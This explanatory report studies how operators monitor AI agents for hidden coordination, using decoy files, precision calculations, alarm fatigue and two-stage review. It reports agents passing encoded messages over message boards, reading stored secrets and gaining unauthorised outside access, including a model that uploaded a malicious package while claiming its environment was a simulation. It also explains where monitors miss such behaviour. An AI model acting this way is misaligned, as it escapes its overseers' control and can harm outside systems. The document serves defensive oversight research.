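A decoy file is one that an agent has no legitimate reason to open. If an agent opens it, the monitor raises an alarm, regardless of what the agent writes or in what language. In the invoice example, the decoy could go in an unused folder of old verdicts, but not among the scanned invoices, because the agents are supposed to open everything there.

Opening the decoy file does not show coordination, because some search tools read every file they can reach, whether or not the agent chose it. The operator can get stronger evidence by putting a different false value in each agent's copy. If the first agent's file gives the total for an invented invoice as 481,207 and the third agent later writes that number, it almost certainly passed from the first agent to the third, even if the operator never saw the channel.

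Random six-digit numbers given to two agents have about a one in a million chance of matching by accident. If the monitor compares a number with the decoys of 10,000 agents, the chance of a match rises to about 1%, so a large group needs longer numbers. The monitor should also decode the agents' text before searching it, since an agent may pass on the number in base64.

The false values must not damage honest work. An agent that finds a file of old answers might use it in good faith, so its instructions should clearly specify which files it is allowed to use. A model could also learn from the false answers during training, so it is safer to put decoys in a small share of runs and exclude those runs from the training data.

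A decoy can also be a website. The operator could set up an old-looking wiki that agents can reach but don't need for any task, and record every edit. Because the operator would run both the site and the agents, its staff could see each post, identify the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning that led to it. They would still miss agents that chose another site, so the list of pages that many agents visit without needing to is also worth keeping.

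## What do false alarms cost when millions of messages are checked?

Hidden coordination is so rare that even an accurate monitor raises far more false alarms than real ones. A person has to review the flagged messages, and a reviewer who finds nothing for days may start to dismiss real cases. Operators can reduce this work by having a stronger model check each alarm first, but that model will wrongly clear some real cases.

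### Precision at a low base rate

Suppose an operator checks N messages, and a share b of them (the base rate) contain hidden coordination. A monitor with recall r flags rbN of these. If its false-positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − b)N innocent messages. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

In a hypothetical company, agents send 1,000,000 messages a day, 10 of which are hidden coordination. A monitor with 80% recall raises alarms for 8 of them. In the table, each alarm is assumed to take a person five minutes to check.

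| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7.4% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 44% | 1.5 hours |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, while at 0.01% one person could almost manage. Better recall hardly helps, since even a monitor that caught all 10 messages it was looking for would have a precision of only 0.1% at the 1% rate.

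Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. Axelsson (2000) described it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring how rare something is when they interpret a positive test. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log entries a day, 20 of which contain traces of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Several of the detectors Axelsson compared had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

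The operator also learns very little from a negative result. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 99.9998% of the invented company's unflagged messages are innocent, compared with 99.999% of all its messages.

Real cases are also unlikely to arrive at a steady 10 a day. Suppose a whole year's 3,650 hidden messages come in one week, because agents have discovered a message board. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, every alarm in the other 51 weeks is false. In the week of the outbreak, there are about 417 real alarms a day on top of the usual 100 false ones, and precision rises to 81%. The operator should therefore track the daily number of alarms, because a jump from 100 to more than 500 is a reason to investigate even before anyone has opened a message.

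### How errors accumulate for each agent

A low false-positive rate per message can still be a high rate per agent. If an innocent agent sends n messages and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages and its errors are independent, an innocent agent that sends 200 messages a day has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once that day. At a company where 5,000 such agents send a million messages a day, the monitor would flag about 900 innocent agents daily. To flag only 1% of innocent agents each day, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per message.

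The operator could investigate an agent only after two alarms, which would reduce the 18% to 1.7% if errors were independent. But an agent's messages usually resemble each other. An agent that handles images may send base64 all day, and a monitor that mistakes one image for a hidden message will probably mistake the next one too. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every message from five of the 5,000 agents and none from the others. It still raises 1,000 false alarms, but they concern only 0.1% of the agents, and waiting for a second alarm clears none of those agents. Grouping the alarms by agent works better here, because a reviewer can explain all 200 of an agent's alarms by checking its task once.

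Many agents can also trigger the same false alarm at once, for example if the operator changes a message template they all use. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in social media, where a bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A sudden rise in alarms can therefore come from a fault in the monitor rather than from collusion.

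Misses cluster for the same reason. If errors were independent, a monitor that catches 80% of hidden messages would catch at least one of three 99% of the time. But a monitor that misses a code word in the first message will probably miss it in the third too.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Spam researchers worked out how certain a filter should be before it acts. Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, assume that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as costly as letting a spam message through. If p is the probability that a message is spam, blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1 − p) and delivering it has an expected cost of p. Blocking is cheaper when

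p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right value of λ depends on what happens to a blocked message. In *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000), the same group used a λ of 999 for a filter that deletes messages, which gives a threshold of 99.9%. Despite its high precision and recall, the filter was not worth using, because one lost legitimate message outweighed 998 blocked spam messages. When senders had another way to get through, such as a private address they were asked to use instead, the researchers set λ to 9 or 1, which lowered the threshold to 90% or 50% and made the filter useful. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000) shows that as λ increases, precision gradually rises but recall falls.

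For messages between agents, a miss usually costs more than a false alarm. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a miss may allow a serious intrusion to continue. Suppose that checking an alarm costs $5 and that a missed message costs $5,000 on average. Then λ is 0.001, and an alarm is worth checking if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the company would spend about $50,000 a day to prevent $40,000 of damage. At 0.01%, it would spend $540 to prevent the same damage. If the average miss cost $50,000, the monitor with the 1% false-positive rate would be worth running despite its precision of 0.08%, because it would prevent $400,000 of damage a day for about $50,000.

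The cost of missing a hidden message is very hard to estimate. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs, and the outside investigation used about $400,000 in API credits. Most hidden messages do far less harm. For example, the first note on OpenAI's message board was only a request for a missing file. Catching a message saves money only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's agents kept using message boards after an internal team noticed one in late May.

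The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. In tests where Claude models broke into outside systems, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a false alarm near the end of such a run could waste a day or more. OpenAI's 30-minute rule can also waste time, because staff may pause innocent agents while they check. It makes sense to set a low threshold for reading a message and a higher one for stopping an agent, unless the suspected action could do damage before anyone can review it.

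*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting for more evidence makes more sense when an alarm flags odd wording than when it flags a possible break-in, because a break-in can progress quickly. OpenAI's agents read its stored secrets within three hours of the alert on 19 July.

### Wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram

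Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checks far more messages than any operator of agents is likely to. In January 2025, it announced moderation changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75% since then. According to the latest worldwide figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026.

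The same errors can look large or small depending on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was wrong, but these mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content posted. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation, but such a rate means little unless the platform explains whether it is a share of removals or of all content.

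Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total. Meta counts its content in hundreds of billions, so it wrongly removed at most about one piece in 3,800. If the invented company's monitor matched that rate, it would raise about 260 false alarms a day, and only 3% of its alarms would be real. About 90% of Meta's removals are correct because forbidden posts are much more common than hidden coordination.

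Overall precision can also hide low precision for one kind of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 70% precision, overall precision would be 94%, although nearly a third of the removals for violence would be wrong. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each kind of violation before adding up the errors. An operator should do the same for encodings, code words and off-channel messages.

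A company can halve its mistaken removals without improving detection if it removes half as many posts with the same precision. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's mistakes fell by half in the first months after its policy changes, but Meta also removed less content, and violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook.

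These figures also depend on people who decide which removals were correct. Meta sometimes has two people label the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements. Collusion is harder to label because a reviewer can compare a post with a written rule but may not know what an agent meant by "tidy". This will make an operator's estimate of its monitor's precision less certain.

### Alarm fatigue

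People who receive too many false alarms tend to stop trusting them. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could work with a system whose alarms were half false, and considered even this optimistic. There had been no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but research on people who supervise power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships suggested that most would no longer trust such a system at all. Even the best monitor in the table above has a precision of 44%, so more than half its alarms would be false. This evidence is old and comes from people who also had a plant or ship to run, so a full-time reviewer of agents' messages might tolerate more false alarms.

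At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer can check 96 alarms in an eight-hour day. With a precision of 0.08%, the reviewer would see a real one about once every 13 working days. If boredom or habit led the reviewer to dismiss half of the real alarms, the company would catch 40% of hidden messages instead of 80%, and tests of the monitor alone would not detect the loss.

Anthropic had a related problem in the spring of 2026 with training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or easy to cheat in, and a person had to judge each one. Problems began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments during that time. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which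 left flawed environments in training for longer.

Anthropic doesn't say whether these reviewers were tired of false alarms, short of time or mistaken. Real problems were common in this case, so a low base rate cannot be the whole explanation. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise.

An operator can measure how often reviewers miss real cases by planting known ones among the alarms. If reviewers recognise only 12 of 20 planted cases, the operator can roughly estimate that they miss 40% of the real cases that reach them. The planted cases also give reviewers something to find on days when every other alarm is false.

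### Two-stage review

The most direct way to reduce fatigue is to send people fewer false alarms. A monitor that uses little compute screens every message, and a stronger model examines only the messages it flags. The table applies this to the invented company, under the assumptions that the stronger model keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, and that human reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases they see.

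| | Hidden messages left | Innocent messages left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the cheap monitor | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Kept by the stronger model | 7.2 | 100 | 6.7% |
| Recognised by reviewers | 6.5 | Few | High |

Review time falls from 834 hours a day to about nine, and overall recall falls from 80% to 65% once the reviewers' own mistakes are included. If the cheap monitor costs $0.002 per message and the stronger model costs 100 times as much, each would cost about $2,000 a day, because the stronger model reads only 1% of the messages. Human review at $60 an hour would cost about $540 a day instead of $50,000.

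The stronger model sees only the messages that the first monitor flags, so it cannot catch anything the first monitor missed. If the operator tests it only on flagged messages, it may look almost perfect because the test leaves out the hardest cases.

An operator might therefore run both monitors on every message and investigate if either raises an alarm. If each catches 80% of the hidden messages, together they catch 96% if their misses are independent, but still only 80% if they miss the same ones. Using the stronger model to search unflagged messages would not find those shared misses either, because it would overlook them again. Human spot checks would take too long to find a miss, since only two of the company's 990,000 unflagged messages contain hidden messages.

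The stronger model also saves people less work if it makes the same mistakes as the cheap monitor. If it repeated 20% of the cheap monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, people would have to check 2,000 innocent messages a day.

Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the chain of thought and found they would have missed this incident because they too accepted the model's reasoning. Another model reading the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake, so a useful second check would rely on different evidence, such as a network log showing that the connection was real.

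### Alarm volumes at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic published figures for the monitors that check its staff's use of AI agents. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning, and flags 1.2% of the traffic it checks. Another also reads the prompts. Its early version flagged 0.3% of traffic, while a newer version that reasons before answering flags 1%. In 69 test runs where an agent completed a hidden side task, the newer version caught 93% and the early one 70%, but the newer version flags about three times as much traffic.

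A further filter discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, which would cut 10,000 flags per million exchanges to 500. Another tool summarises the rest to highlight the most worrying actions, and researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive actions) a week. If agents' traffic grows but the number of researchers doesn't, people will read a smaller share of the alarms.

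Anthropic tested the filtering by adding five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic, and four of them reached a researcher. With only five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the later filtering concentrates on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

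Anthropic checks only a sample of some traffic to save computing costs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, reports that the monitor that reads prompts checks 25% of exchanges in which common coding agents take significant actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. At 25%, the monitor has a 99.7% chance of reading at least one of an agent's 20 exchanges. At 0.2%, the chance is only 33% even if the agent has 200 exchanges. If a single message contains the evidence, a monitor with 80% recall that samples at this lower rate would catch it 0.16% of the time.

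A search for one specific danger can produce far fewer alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search old conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. All but 62 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those 62. Most of the alarms were therefore easy to explain once Anthropic knew who wrote the messages, but the count doesn't show how many harmful conversations the model missed.

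Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access was much larger. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. People would have needed about 767,000 hours to read them at five minutes each, so Claude reviewed them instead. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Anthropic had left out the transcripts containing that incident because it had not realised they came from tests with internet access.
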